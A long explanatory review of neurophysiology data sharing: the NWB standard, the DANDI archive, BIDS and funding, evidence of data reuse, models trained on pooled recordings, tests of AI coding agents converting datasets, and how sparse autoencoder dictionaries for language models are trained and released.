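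NWB 2.0 grew out of BRAINformat, an earlier project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The Kavli Foundation paid for the beta version, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then gave Berkeley Lab and the Allen Institute $2 million to continue the work. The team released NWB 2.0 in January 2019.

The main change was to divide the standard into four parts that developers can alter separately:

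- *Specification language*: the rules for writing definitions. It has four building blocks, which are groups (similar to folders), datasets (arrays of values), attributes (small labels attached to either) and links.
- *Schema*: the definitions themselves, which set out the types of neurophysiology data and what each must include.
- *Storage*: the method of turning groups and datasets into bytes on a disk. NWB mainly uses HDF5, a general scientific format that many programming languages can open.
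- *Programming interfaces*: the libraries that researchers use to read and write files. There is one for Python, PyNWB, and one for MATLAB, MatNWB, and each can open files that the other wrote.

Types in the schema can inherit from more general types. TimeSeries, the most general type for measurements over time, holds values, their unit and their timing. ElectricalSeries, the type for voltages from electrodes, inherits all of this and adds a required link to the table of electrodes. A program that can plot any TimeSeries can therefore also plot voltages, even if its author did not design it for electrode data.

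Because the schema is separate from the storage code, the team can add a data type without rewriting that code, or change the storage without redefining any types. By 2022 the team had a prototype that stored NWB data in Zarr, a format that suits cloud storage because it splits large arrays into small pieces. Developers can also write an interface in a new programming language from the schema alone.

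The drawback is that translating between the parts takes a good deal of code. PyNWB translates between them at run time, which makes it flexible enough for trying out new kinds of storage. MatNWB generates its MATLAB code from the schema in advance, which makes it easier to maintain but ties it more closely to one kind of storage. Neurodata Without Borders' *Supporting NWB*, an early 2026 appeal for funding, reports more than 750,000 lines of code in 23 repositories.

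### Adding new kinds of data

NWB lets anyone write an extension, because no committee can list in advance everything that neuroscientists will want to record. An extension is a set of new definitions in the same specification language as the core schema.

Benjamin Dichter's extension for computer simulations of neurons is a small example. A simulation can calculate the voltage in many compartments of one cell, such as the cell body and different stretches of its branches, but the core schema had no place to store these voltages. The extension defines a table called Compartments, which lists each compartment's number and position, and CompartmentSeries, a TimeSeries that links to the table. The definitions take about 50 lines of Python, and a template provides most of the other files.

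Authors can list their extensions in a public catalogue, which includes one for the surface shape of a patient's cortex and another for a specialised kind of microscopy. If an extension becomes popular, its owners can propose it for the core schema. NWB's technical team reviews the proposal, then a working group of likely users, then the public. A new type therefore gets some use in real experiments before it becomes part of the schema that all NWB users share.

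Some extensions describe the data of one laboratory or even one experiment, and two groups with the same new instrument may write different extensions for it. Both groups' files will be valid NWB, but a program written for one group's files may not work with the other's.

### From a laboratory's disk to DANDI

Most laboratories record data in whatever format their equipment produces and convert it later. In the symposium report *Open Data In Neurophysiology*, Gillon, Baker and colleagues (2025) recommend two tools that make conversion easier: NeuroConv, a Python library, and NWB GUIDE, a desktop program. By 2022, SpikeInterface could convert more than 19 manufacturers' formats.

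These tools work best for common commercial equipment. A stimulus program written by a former student has its own format, so someone in the laboratory must write code to convert it and align the clocks at the same step. A grant summary from NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders, calls converting data after the experiment inefficient and error-prone. The grant supports AqNWB, software that lets recording systems write NWB files during the experiment. Gillon and colleagues think that common standards for commercial recording systems would take most of the burden off researchers.

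The converted data still need metadata to describe them, and some of that information may exist only in a notebook or someone's memory. Deciding what to write down before the first recording is much easier than reconstructing it after the experimenter has left. Rübel and colleagues observe that metadata vary a lot between experiments, even within one laboratory.

*Validation.* Software then compares the file with the schema. It can find a missing electrode table or an array of the wrong shape, but it can't check whether the contents are true. A file that places every electrode in the wrong brain region will pass. So will a file that includes the running speeds Farrell and colleagues left out because the wheel was sideways.

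*Uploading.* DANDI groups files into datasets called Dandisets and sorts the files by animal. It takes most of the information for its search page from the files, so a laboratory that filled in the species and recording method doesn't have to enter them again. Depositors choose between two licences, according to AWS's *Distributed Archives for Neurophysiology Data Integration (DANDI)*. Both allow reuse, and one requires credit.

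A laboratory can keep adding to a draft dataset on DANDI for as long as the project lasts. When the laboratory publishes a version, DANDI freezes the files and gives them a permanent identifier. Correcting a mistake after that requires a new version, and the old one stays available.

Depositors also have to decide whether to upload the raw voltages, and Gillon and colleagues say the field needs guidelines on this. Neurodata Without Borders reports about 398 terabytes in 120,000 files, an average of 3.3 gigabytes per file, whereas one raw session from the Allen Neuropixels survey takes about 1.2 terabytes. Most of the files therefore can't contain complete raw recordings of that kind, which suggests that most depositors don't upload them.

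Anyone can view and download DANDI Archive's public datasets without registering, according to its *Using DANDI*. Users can also stream a file over the internet instead of downloading all of it. The software reads the file's structure first, then loads values only when the user asks for them. This saves a lot of time for someone who wants the spike times of a few neurons, but little for someone who wants to rerun spike sorting, which requires all the voltages. DANDI also offers cloud computers close to the data, which users can run analyses on through a web browser.

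The streaming example printed in the paper by Rübel and colleagues stops with an error because it opens the file under one variable name and tries to read it under another. It also uses the draft version of the dataset, which the owners can change at any time. Anyone who adapts the code for a study should use a published version instead, or the same code may give different results later.

Changes to the format can also cause problems for users through no fault of their own. For example, when the Allen Institute updated its Neuropixels files, older copies of the AllenSDK couldn't open them. Dividing NWB into four parts does little to prevent this, because the AllenSDK is a separate program with its own requirements for a file's contents. A frozen version on DANDI would have kept the old files available, though users would eventually have needed old software to read them.

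### Too strict and too loose

Researchers disagree about how strict a standard for such varied experiments should be. Some find NWB too restrictive because it has no place for data from a new instrument. Others want it to be stricter because they are trying to pool fifty datasets that name brain areas or describe tasks in different ways.

The designers answer the first complaint with extensions and the second by comparing NWB with NIX, a more general format for scientific data. NIX leaves users to decide how to describe a neurophysiology experiment, so files from different laboratories vary more in structure and are harder to combine. NWB at least specifies where electrode positions go and what a series of voltages must include.

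But Rübel and colleagues accept that standardization is unfinished. In 2022, working groups were still trying to agree on how to describe an animal's genes, positions in the brain and behavioural tasks. This matters a lot for reuse, because two NWB files may both contain a valid table of trials, one with a column named "choice" and the other "response", and software cannot determine whether the two columns mean the same thing.

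### The dispute with eLife's reviewers

eLife at first rejected the paper on NWB. In the published reviews, the referees agreed that the project was worthwhile but that the manuscript read like a press release. They wanted a fairer comparison with other formats and a better case for adopting this one.

One reviewer raised the problem of incentives, since laboratories do the work of converting their data while others get the immediate benefits. The reviewer also thought that the paper overstated adoption, because many of the listed laboratories may have contributed a test dataset without using NWB in their daily work. The reviewer argued that formats spread when they come with a tool that people want. Several analysis toolboxes had become popular in neuroscience, and their users had adopted the data format along with the tool. The reviewer advised the NWB team to put more effort into such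 tools.

In their reply, Rübel and colleagues pointed to popular programs that already supported NWB, including SpikeInterface and two packages for calcium imaging. This only partly answers the objection, because SpikeInterface also reads many other formats and a laboratory can get all its benefits without using NWB. The paper itself argues that such software can open many kinds of file but can't supply descriptions that the laboratory never wrote down. That is true, but again, those descriptions mostly help whoever uses the data later.

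Another reviewer asked for evidence that easier access to data had produced new biological insights. The revised paper added examples of experiments stored in NWB and a table that rates NWB and DANDI against other ways of sharing data. The authors did most of the rating themselves, and neither addition shows that easier access led to a discovery. eLife published the paper in 2022, after an appeal against the rejection.

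The reviewer's worry about incentives has proved fairly accurate. Shortly before the main grant ended, Ashley Juavinett, who wrote an online textbook on working with NWB data, told the news site The Transmitter that the early effort had gone into getting datasets into the format, and that use of those datasets had yet to catch up.

Funders' rules give laboratories another reason to convert their data. *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* (Iyer, Maxson Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 policy for researchers funded by the BRAIN Initiative, the NIH programme that also funds DANDI. They must deposit their data in an approved archive every six months. The data stay private until the first paper appears or the award ends, whichever comes first. Such a rule can fill an archive without changing how laboratories work, because they can comply by converting copies of their files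 just before each deadline.

### BIDS and OpenNeuro

Human brain imaging has its own standard, the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), and an archive that requires it, OpenNeuro. BIDS is simpler than NWB. It mostly keeps images in formats that researchers already use, prescribes file and folder names, and puts metadata in small text files, so a person can browse a dataset and understand much of it without special software. This works well for a scan that comes from one machine, and hospital scanners already share a common file format. Neurophysiology was harder to standardize. Maryann Martone, who took part in NWB's early planning, remembers "a lot of homegrown rigs, homegrown pipelines."

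Iyer and colleagues compared the BRAIN Initiative's seven archives as of June 2024. One of them, DABI, mainly holds recordings from electrodes inside human patients' brains and accepts data in many formats.

| Archive | Accepted formats | Public datasets | NIH funding to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenNeuro | BIDS | 1,076 | $7.3 million |
| DANDI | NWB and BIDS | 640 | $8.3 million |
| DABI | Ten, including NWB and MATLAB files | 110 | $6.2 million |

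The strictest of the three archives has the most datasets, so a compulsory format evidently doesn't keep depositors away. This doesn't show that strictness attracts them, because brain scans are far more common than recordings from inside patients' brains, and many patient datasets need privacy controls that make them harder to share.

A shared format also lets archives exchange data. NEMAR, an archive for electrical and magnetic recordings from outside the head, gets all its data through OpenNeuro. Both use BIDS, so a laboratory uploads its files once and they appear in both archives.

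BIDS and NWB overlap more than their origins suggest. BIDS now covers recordings from electrodes placed inside the human skull, as NWB does, and DANDI follows the BIDS convention of putting key details in file names. Rübel and colleagues still list closer compatibility between BIDS and NWB as future work.

### Growth, and the end of the main grant

DANDI held 71 datasets, totaling 18 terabytes, when eLife's reviewers first assessed the NWB paper. By the time of the reply to the reviews, it held 138 NWB datasets, totaling 157 terabytes. The number of NWB datasets had passed 350 by mid-2025, and *NeuroDataReHack 2026*, a call for workshop applications with a February deadline, put it above 450. Iyer and colleagues gave an earlier but higher count of 640, presumably because they included datasets in other formats. That would also explain why Gillon and colleagues reported nearly a petabyte on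 DANDI in mid-2025, over twice the volume that NWB later gave for its own format.

While the archive grew, the NWB team was nearing the end of a BRAIN Initiative grant that had paid it more than $1 million a year since 2021. The grant was due to end on 28 February 2026, and before that date The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff* reported that the team had found no replacement. In its appeal, NWB said that losing the funding would dissolve the group that develops and maintains the software.

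Oliver Rübel, who led the grant with Dichter, compared the likely result to an unmaintained road, which stays usable for a while but develops potholes and is never extended to the new city. Existing files should be fairly safe, because ordinary HDF5 software can open them. The parts that need to keep changing are at greater risk. The grant had paid for training and for support of newer methods, such as software that tracks an animal's posture in video. Without such work, laboratories with new methods would have to write their own extensions or go back to private formats.

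The BRAIN Initiative's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, and one of its two funding sources, the 21st Century Cures Act, ends after the 2026 fiscal year. According to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, 150 organisations have asked Congress for $468 million to fill the gap. DANDI's grant is separate from NWB's but comes from the same programme, so the archive is exposed to the same cuts.

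NWB has not shut down. Neurodata Without Borders' statistics page, *DANDI*, had charts from 28 May 2026, three months after the grant's end date. Neurodata Without Borders' *NeuroDataReHack 2026* announced that the team's yearly workshop on reusing data was scheduled for July and would last seven days, up from five. Neuromatch's *Workshop 3* lists a class by Dichter on NWB and DANDI for 30 November 2026.

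However, teaching and automatic charts cost much less than maintaining the software, and it is unclear whether anyone has replaced the main grant. The Transmitter reported that smaller grants would allow some projects to continue, including a new programming interface. The Kavli Foundation's *Neuro Open Source Software* still lists NWB among the projects it supports, as it has since 2014.

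## Finding out whether later work builds on shared resources

DANDI now holds more than 800 datasets and about 885 terabytes, and total transfers to users passed 8 petabytes in 2025, according to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*. That is about nine times the size of the archive, but transfer volume doesn't measure what people did with the data. Someone training a model, for example, may stream the same files dozens of times.

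### Why citations miscount reuse

Citation counts seem more informative than download counts, but they can be far too low. In 2015 the GENIE Project at the Janelia Research Campus released calibration data for calcium imaging, from neurons recorded in two ways at once. Researchers can use the data to test methods for inferring spikes from fluorescence. De Vries and colleagues found only five citations of the dataset in Google Scholar, but a closer look at the literature suggested that over 100 papers had probably used it. Many of these cite the article published with the data, some mention only the website that hosts the files, and others give no source.

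Counting citations of an article that describes a dataset may greatly overstate how often the data are reused. *The Role of Data Papers in Scientific Data Dissemination and Reuse* used language models to sort such citations by purpose, and found that most provide description or context and involve no reuse of the data. A count of citations to the dataset itself may instead be far too low.

Permanent identifiers for datasets would make reuse easier to track if authors always included them, but they often don't. De Vries and colleagues regret not making identifiers an integral part of the Visual Coding releases. For now, the only reliable way to count reuse is to find the papers and read them, so the count depends on how thoroughly someone searches.

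### A few datasets account for most known reuse

CRCNS, the archive that imposes no format, lists 111 publications that used its data. De Vries and colleagues found from this list that 28 of the archive's 150 datasets had been reused at least once, four of them more than ten times each. By this count, about four-fifths of the datasets had no recorded reuse outside the laboratory that made them.

Reuse is probably more common than the list suggests, because the list must miss many papers. CRCNS also hosts the GENIE data, which alone may have had almost as many uses as the list records for the entire archive. The list may miss more papers for popular datasets than for obscure ones, in which case reuse is even more concentrated than it appears.

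By the end of 2022, the Allen Institute's two Visual Coding surveys had been used in 104 publications or preprints, with first authors at 50 institutions. This is nearly as many as CRCNS lists for 150 datasets. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the institute had good reason to search thoroughly for users of its data. It also had advantages few laboratories can match. De Vries and colleagues attribute the reuse to the size of the surveys, the documentation, the AllenSDK software, and an outreach programme with conference tutorials and a summer workshop.

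Even Benjamin Dichter, whose company has a financial stake in NWB and DANDI, wrote in The Transmitter that "comparatively few researchers" take advantage of open datasets. Dichter has an interest in making reuse look successful, so this admission deserves more weight than the essay's optimism. Dichter blames a lack of awareness, uncertainty about how to use the data, and a culture that values new recordings more highly than old ones. Better file formats address only the uncertainty, and only in part.

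### What outsiders did with the Allen surveys

De Vries and colleagues sort the 104 papers into three kinds of use: making discoveries, validating methods and checking results from other experiments.

A study by Fritsche and colleagues (2022) is a good example of a discovery made from shared data. Neurons in visual cortex respond less to a stimulus that has just been shown, and the study measured how long this effect lasts. In 2,365 neurons from the Neuropixels survey, showing a grating once weakened the response to the same orientation up to eight presentations, or 22 seconds, later, even with other gratings in between. The effect occurred in all six visual areas of the cortex, but neurons in the visual thalamus recovered after one or two presentations. Nobody had designed the survey to study this, but its stimuli happened to suit the question.

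The hippocampal recordings were even further from the survey's purpose, but at least three studies used them:

- Nitzan and colleagues (2022) looked for sharp-wave ripples, fast oscillations that may help to send information out of the hippocampus. Each ripple coincided with a brief increase in functional connectivity between the hippocampus and the whole visual cortex.
- Jeong and colleagues (2023) found that some neurons in visual cortex responded mainly to ripples from the upper part of the hippocampus, while others in the same areas were more closely tied to ripples from its middle part.
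- Purandare and Mehta (2023) found that many hippocampal neurons fired during particular moments of a film, often as reliably as neurons in visual cortex. When the film's frames appeared in a random order, this selectivity disappeared in the hippocampus but not in visual cortex.

All of these studies easily meet the working criterion for accumulation. Their main results come from recordings across many brain regions at once, which few laboratories could have made.

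Using shared data to validate a method is often a weaker case of building on it. Montijn and colleagues (2021) developed ZETA, a test of whether a neuron responds to an event. Most such tests require the user to choose a time bin, and a poor choice can hide a response, but ZETA needs no time bin. The team demonstrated it on a part of the Neuropixels survey in which the institute had used flashes of blue light to activate one type of inhibitory neuron and so identify those cells. ZETA detected them, along with nearby neurons that the flashes first suppressed and later released from inhibition. The demonstration was effective, but the method didn't depend on these data, and the team could probably have shown its value with other recordings.

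The third kind of use is to support a result obtained from other data. Stringer and colleagues (2021) imaged up to 50,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex. From this activity, they could distinguish gratings whose orientations differed by less than 0.4 degrees, about 100 times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. Calcium imaging might misrepresent how much neurons vary from one presentation to the next, which would affect the estimate, so they compared their recordings with the Allen electrode data and found nearly identical variability. The main finding did not need the Allen data, but without them the check would have required a second set of experiments with different equipment.

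A count of 104 papers includes all three kinds of use. It measures demand for the data well, but it would overstate how many findings required them.

### From shared recordings to a default sorter

Most reuse that people count is a single step, in which a paper uses an existing dataset. Accumulation in a stronger sense requires several steps, each using the result of the one before. Buccino and colleagues document most of one such chain, which includes the hybrid tests at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics.

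| Link | Evidence | Documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared recordings supply spike templates | SpikeInterface's template library includes waveforms from the IBL's brain-wide recordings | Yes |
| Templates make hybrid tests | The institute added spikes with these waveforms to 36 of its Neuropixels 1.0 recordings | Yes |
| Tests decide the default sorter | The institute replaced Kilosort2.5 with Kilosort4 in November 2024 and gives the test results as its reason | Yes |
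| The sorter processes new recordings | Kilosort4 had sorted 468 sessions by August 2025 | Yes |
| Outsiders build on the new recordings | It is unclear how many of these sessions other researchers have used | No |

The documented links vary in strength. The institute makes many Neuropixels 1.0 recordings, so with some extra work it could have extracted templates from its own data. For Neuropixels 2.0, the team took waveforms from Neuropixels Ultra, a probe whose electrodes are much more closely spaced, and calculated how each spike would look on the 2.0 layout. The Ultra waveforms would have been harder to replace. The third link is strong because the team states its reason for switching, although the Kilosort developers' own tests had already favoured Kilosort4.

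The last link would complete the cycle, since recordings sorted with the better program could supply templates for the next round of tests. The pipeline already writes its output as NWB files, but someone has to add details of the animal and its behaviour before sharing them. A related project on DANDI, DANDI Compute: AIND Ephys, is described there as an experiment in reproducible computing. It began in January 2026, and as of 1 May its entry in DANDI Archive's *Public Dandisets* still listed results as expected in a few months. There is stronger evidence that the software has spread than there is about the recordings, as about 50 researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute use the same pipeline.

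A chain like this also passes on mistakes. Hybrid tests reveal little about neurons that earlier sorters missed, so a sorter could do well on these tests, become the default and miss the same kinds of neurons in hundreds of new sessions.

Shared processing increases this risk, but separate processing has drawbacks too. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) reports that its earlier approaches to spike sorting gave inconsistent results, so it built one standard pipeline for over a thousand Neuropixels recordings. This removes differences that come only from the software, but a bug then affects every recording in the same way, so comparing results between laboratories can no longer reveal it. The missing spikes at the edges of Kilosort's batches affected data from the IBL, the Allen Institute and an earlier public dataset. However, users could see the pattern clearly only because hundreds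 of recordings had the same fault. Anyone who still has the raw voltages can correct such an error by sorting them again, but it remains in any study that used only the spike times.

### Models trained on pooled recordings

Some researchers now use shared recordings to train large neural networks. Combining recordings is difficult because no two animals have the same neurons. A language model can learn from millions of documents because they share a vocabulary, but the tenth neuron in one recording does not correspond to the tenth neuron in another. Even in one animal, the electrodes may pick up different cells on different days.

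*A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (Azabou, Arora and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model called POYO. It receives each spike as a separate item, made up of the spike's time and a list of numbers representing the neuron. The model learns these numbers during training, so neurons with similar roles can get similar lists even if they come from different animals. To use POYO on a new recording, researchers can keep the main part of the model fixed and learn only the numbers for the new neurons and the new session, or they can let the whole model adjust, which is called fine-tuning.

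The team trained POYO to predict a monkey's hand movements from activity in the brain's movement areas. The team measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For 100 sessions from three monkeys, it compared separate models with one model trained on all the sessions. Pooling raised the average R² from 0.935 to 0.951 for simple reaches to one of eight targets, and from 0.840 to 0.874 for continuous movements between random targets. Sessions with few trials gained most. The pooled model was larger, but a small pooled model also beat the average of the separate ones, so size alone doesn't explain the gain.

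A second version, POYO-1, used public recordings from seven monkeys in three laboratories. The team left the data as they were, although some laboratories had sorted the spikes and others had only marked each time the voltage crossed a threshold. The table compares POYO-1 with models trained from scratch on a single session.

| New recordings | Trained from scratch | POYO-1, new neurons only | POYO-1, fine-tuned |
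|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar monkey, simple reaches | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| New monkey, simple reaches | 0.919 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| New monkey, random targets | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| New monkey and equipment, maze task | 0.947 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| New monkey and equipment, random targets | 0.685 | 0.729 | 0.738 |

Pooling helped most with the harder random-target task and made almost no difference where a single session already gave good results. Each row with new equipment is based on one session, so small differences there mean little. On random-target sessions from the original laboratory, POYO-1, which was also trained on other laboratories' data, did slightly worse than the model trained on that laboratory's recordings alone.

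POYO clearly meets the working criterion for building on earlier work, because no single laboratory had recorded such a varied set of monkeys and tasks. Azabou, Pan and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to calcium imaging in *Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions*, training a model on all of the Allen Brain Observatory's imaging data. This was another use of the survey that its designers had not planned.

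A better-known model predicts in the other direction, from what a mouse sees to its neural activity. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, showed mice natural videos and recorded their visual cortex with calcium imaging. One part of the model computes the image's position from the mouse's point of view, and another represents the mouse's running and pupil size. A large shared core combines this information, and a final part converts the core's output into a prediction of each neuron's activity.

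Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other parts to four new mice. The controls had the same design, but every part, including the core, was trained on one mouse. Accuracy was measured as the correlation between predicted and actual responses, scaled so that 1 is the best possible score given the noise in the recordings. The models with the shared core passed 0.65 for every mouse with less than 30 minutes of data, while the controls needed over 60. The shared core also helped with stimuli absent from all the training data. For drifting striped patches, models with the shared core reached 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video, while the controls needed more than an hour.

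This saving matters most when nobody can record more data. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded neurons in a mouse and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope, a process that destroys it. The recordings averaged only 42 minutes. Models trained on a single recording scored 0.48 to 0.65, and using the shared core raised the range to 0.58 to 0.76.

However, Wang and colleagues trained the core on their own recordings. The study is good evidence that pooling helps, but not that laboratories can get the same benefit by downloading one another's files. Recordings from one team share equipment and procedures, which makes them much easier to combine.

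It is also uncertain how far more data will help. *OmniMouse* (2026) describes a model of mouse visual cortex trained on 323 recordings from 73 mice. The model's accuracy kept improving with more data, but making it larger stopped helping beyond a moderate size. *iBrain* (2026) reports smaller returns from combining spikes with recordings from electrodes inside the skull. Increasing the training data from 500 to 7,160 hours raised R² from 0.882 to 0.914 on one test and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another, with smaller gains after 2,000 hours. One possible reason is that many hours from the same animal are repetitive. If so, new animals and tasks would help more than longer sessions, which would favour archives that collect data from many laboratories. But *BrainWideBench* (2026) cautions that differences between animals and sessions make it harder for a model to learn patterns that apply to all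 of them.

### AI agents as users of archived data

Anyone who pools recordings first has to work out what each file contains and convert it into a common form. This is slow and tedious, and two groups have tested whether AI systems can do it.

In *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*, Magland, Ly and colleagues (2025) built a chat assistant that explores a dataset and a second system that turns the conversation into a tutorial notebook with working code. They tried this on 12 datasets, and a person had to step in for eight of them. For one dataset, the assistant misread a list of event times and drew misleading plots. For another, it repeatedly failed to line up cell outlines with the microscope image, until the user told it to stop trying.

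Thirteen reviewers, none of them authors of the study, mostly rated the finished notebooks moderately or very helpful. The notebooks cost an average of $1.15 each in language model fees, not counting the time of the person supervising. They were introductions to the data, and the assistant usually inspected only one file from each dataset, so someone who wants to analyse every session still has to check whether the other files follow the same pattern. Two of the study's four authors, Dichter and Oliver Rübel, led the main NWB grant, so they had an interest in making the archive look easier to use.

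Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, set a harder test for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They gave the agents the papers, code and data from eight studies of mice. The agents had to convert each dataset into a specified format and use it to train a decoder, a program that predicts the animal's behaviour or the state of the experimental task from its neural activity. Each agent attempted every dataset three times, and Zhang and Branson wrote their own solutions for comparison.

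All 48 attempts produced a file in the right format and a working decoder, but only 11 passed every check on the dataset's size, its contents and the decoder's accuracy. The checks could reject a valid solution because it differed from the reference, and they could miss a serious error. In one attempt on Allen imaging data, Claude Code averaged the activity over such long periods that it erased much of the neural dynamics, yet its decoder was more accurate than the reference decoder.

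Two people therefore judged 1,236 individual decisions by hand. One of them marked 159, or about 13%, as wrong or concerning. An attempt involved about 26 decisions. If mistakes occurred independently at that rate, only about 3% of attempts would be free of them, so an agent could get most steps right and still rarely complete the whole task.

Few of the mistakes made a program crash. The agents kept trials they should have excluded, chose the wrong time resolution or guessed what a variable meant from its name. The same agent also made different mistakes on different attempts. For about 5% of the subtasks, one attempt matched the reference while another was wrong. A careful researcher who checked one conversion and trusted the rest could easily miss this inconsistency.

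A second agent was little help as a checker. Without the reference solution, Claude caught 28% of the mistakes that the first human judge had marked, and Codex caught 56%, with many false alarms. The second human judge caught only 60% of those mistakes but raised far fewer false alarms. The disagreement between the two judges shows how debatable some of these decisions are.

Newer models did better. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 5 averaged 91%, though it still made errors that spoiled some conversions. Zhang and Branson had revised the instructions after seeing how agents failed on the same eight datasets, so the score on an unfamiliar dataset may be lower. They recommend using agents but having a person check the steps where mistakes are most likely.

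The agents did not appear to do better on datasets in NWB or from large consortia than on datasets in laboratories' own formats. They often read the files directly instead of using the official software. Eight datasets are too few to rule out a modest advantage, but the result is consistent with the known problem of inconsistent column names in NWB's trial tables.

Zhang and Branson advise laboratories to release working analysis code, clear variable names and the processed variables that most users will need. They also suggest publishing the expected numbers of animals, sessions, trials and neurons. A laboratory already has these numbers when it writes its paper. A person or an agent could use them to notice if half the trials were missing.

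## Training and releasing dictionaries for language models

Interpretability researchers mostly share trained dictionaries, which are expensive to make, rather than the activations behind them.

### How the two fields correspond

Each stage from recording a brain to labelling its cells has a rough counterpart in a language model.

| Neuroscience | Language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
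| Voltages from a probe | Activations from one point in a model | Anyone with the weights can compute the activations again |
| Spike sorter | Sparse autoencoder | A sorter learns new templates from each recording, while a trained autoencoder keeps the features it has |
| Unit | Feature | A good unit is one physical cell, but a feature has no known physical counterpart |
| Cell label, such as type or brain region | Description of a feature | A cell label can rest on separate evidence, such as anatomy |

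The Allen Institute's probes missed many quiet neurons. Researchers can measure every part of a language model, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues note in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that small dictionaries still completely miss some features that larger ones capture.

Descriptions of features usually rest on weaker evidence than cell labels do. Typically, a program collects the passages on which a feature is strongest, and a language model describes what they have in common. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) outlines this method. The description therefore depends on strengths that the dictionary itself calculated. A neuroscientist can identify a cell's region from images of the brain, or its type from its response to light, without relying only on the spike sorter.

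The comparison between spike sorters and autoencoders is the loosest. Kilosort works on a new mouse because it learns new templates from the new recording. A released dictionary is more like Kilosort's templates than like Kilosort itself, and it fits only the model whose activations trained it. Other researchers can still use it because models, unlike mice, can be copied, so thousands of people can study exactly the same one.

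### From activations to features and back

Let *x* be an activation, a list of *n* numbers. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, gives each of the *M* features in the dictionary a score:

z = W_enc x + b_enc.

Here W_enc is a table of weights with one row per feature, and b_enc is a list of constants, or biases. Most features should be inactive on any given token, so the next step removes low scores. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which presents an earlier Google DeepMind release, use a rule called JumpReLU. Feature *i* has its own threshold θᵢ, and its strength is

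fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights, biases and thresholds to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖f‖₀ (called L0) is the number of active features, and λ sets the price of each one.

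A small example has the activation *x* = (4, 1) and a dictionary of three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero, and every threshold is 1.5.

| Feature | Score | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = −1.6 | 0 |

Only A is active, so the decoder returns 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 0). The squared error is 1. If λ is 2, the loss is 1 + 2 = 3. Lowering B's threshold below 1 would make the reconstruction perfect, but with two active features the loss would rise to 0 + 4 = 4. If λ were 0.5, including B would lower the loss from 1.5 to 1.

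The encoder calculates every strength in one step, so it can count part of an activation twice. For example, the activation (−3, 4) is exactly five times C's direction, and C gets a score of 5. But B overlaps with C and gets a score of 4, so the decoder returns (−3, 8). Kilosort subtracts the best match before searching again, so it would subtract C first and leave nothing for B. A sparse autoencoder has to learn to avoid such errors, for example by giving the encoder different weights from the decoder.

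The number of active features changes in whole steps, so the L0 penalty gives the training procedure no slope to follow, and the Gemma Scope team approximates one near each threshold. Earlier autoencoders instead penalised the sum of the feature strengths, which also weakens features that should be active. TopK, another common design, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, whereas JumpReLU lets the number vary, so a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one.

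Even a small dictionary has many parameters. Each activation vector in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in Gemma Scope, has 2,304 numbers. A dictionary of 16,384 features therefore needs 16,384 × 2,304 weights for the encoder and as many for the decoder, or 75,497,472 in all. Biases and thresholds add about 35,000 parameters. A dictionary of about a million features for the same activations has 4.8 billion parameters, more than the model itself.

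### What a team has to choose

A team has to choose a model before it can train dictionaries for release. Before Gemma Scope, OpenAI had trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features and Anthropic of up to 34 million, according to a comparison in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Those dictionaries covered one layer each of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The weights of both models are private, so outsiders could not have run the dictionaries on new text. Gemma Scope used Google's Gemma 2 models, which anyone can download.

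The next choice is where in the model to read activations. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a list of numbers that later layers take as input. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at all three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models. For the 27B model, they trained them only on the residual stream, and at only three layers.

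To test a dictionary, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They also calculated the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Errors in the residual stream hurt predictions most, probably because all later computation depends on it, while a single MLP contributes only a small part.

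Width, the number of features in a dictionary, ranged from 16,384 to about a million. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they don't necessarily find new kinds of feature. One feature in a narrow dictionary may split into several specialised ones in a wider dictionary, and it is unclear whether this makes the dictionary more or less useful. The best sparsity depends on how the dictionary will be used, so the team released versions with different sparsities for each combination of model, layer, site and width. In total, it released over 2,000 dictionaries covering more than 400 combinations.

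The training text limits where a dictionary works well. The Gemma Scope dictionaries did worst on multilingual text from the European Parliament, possibly because their training text was mostly English. They did best on formulaic mathematics problems.

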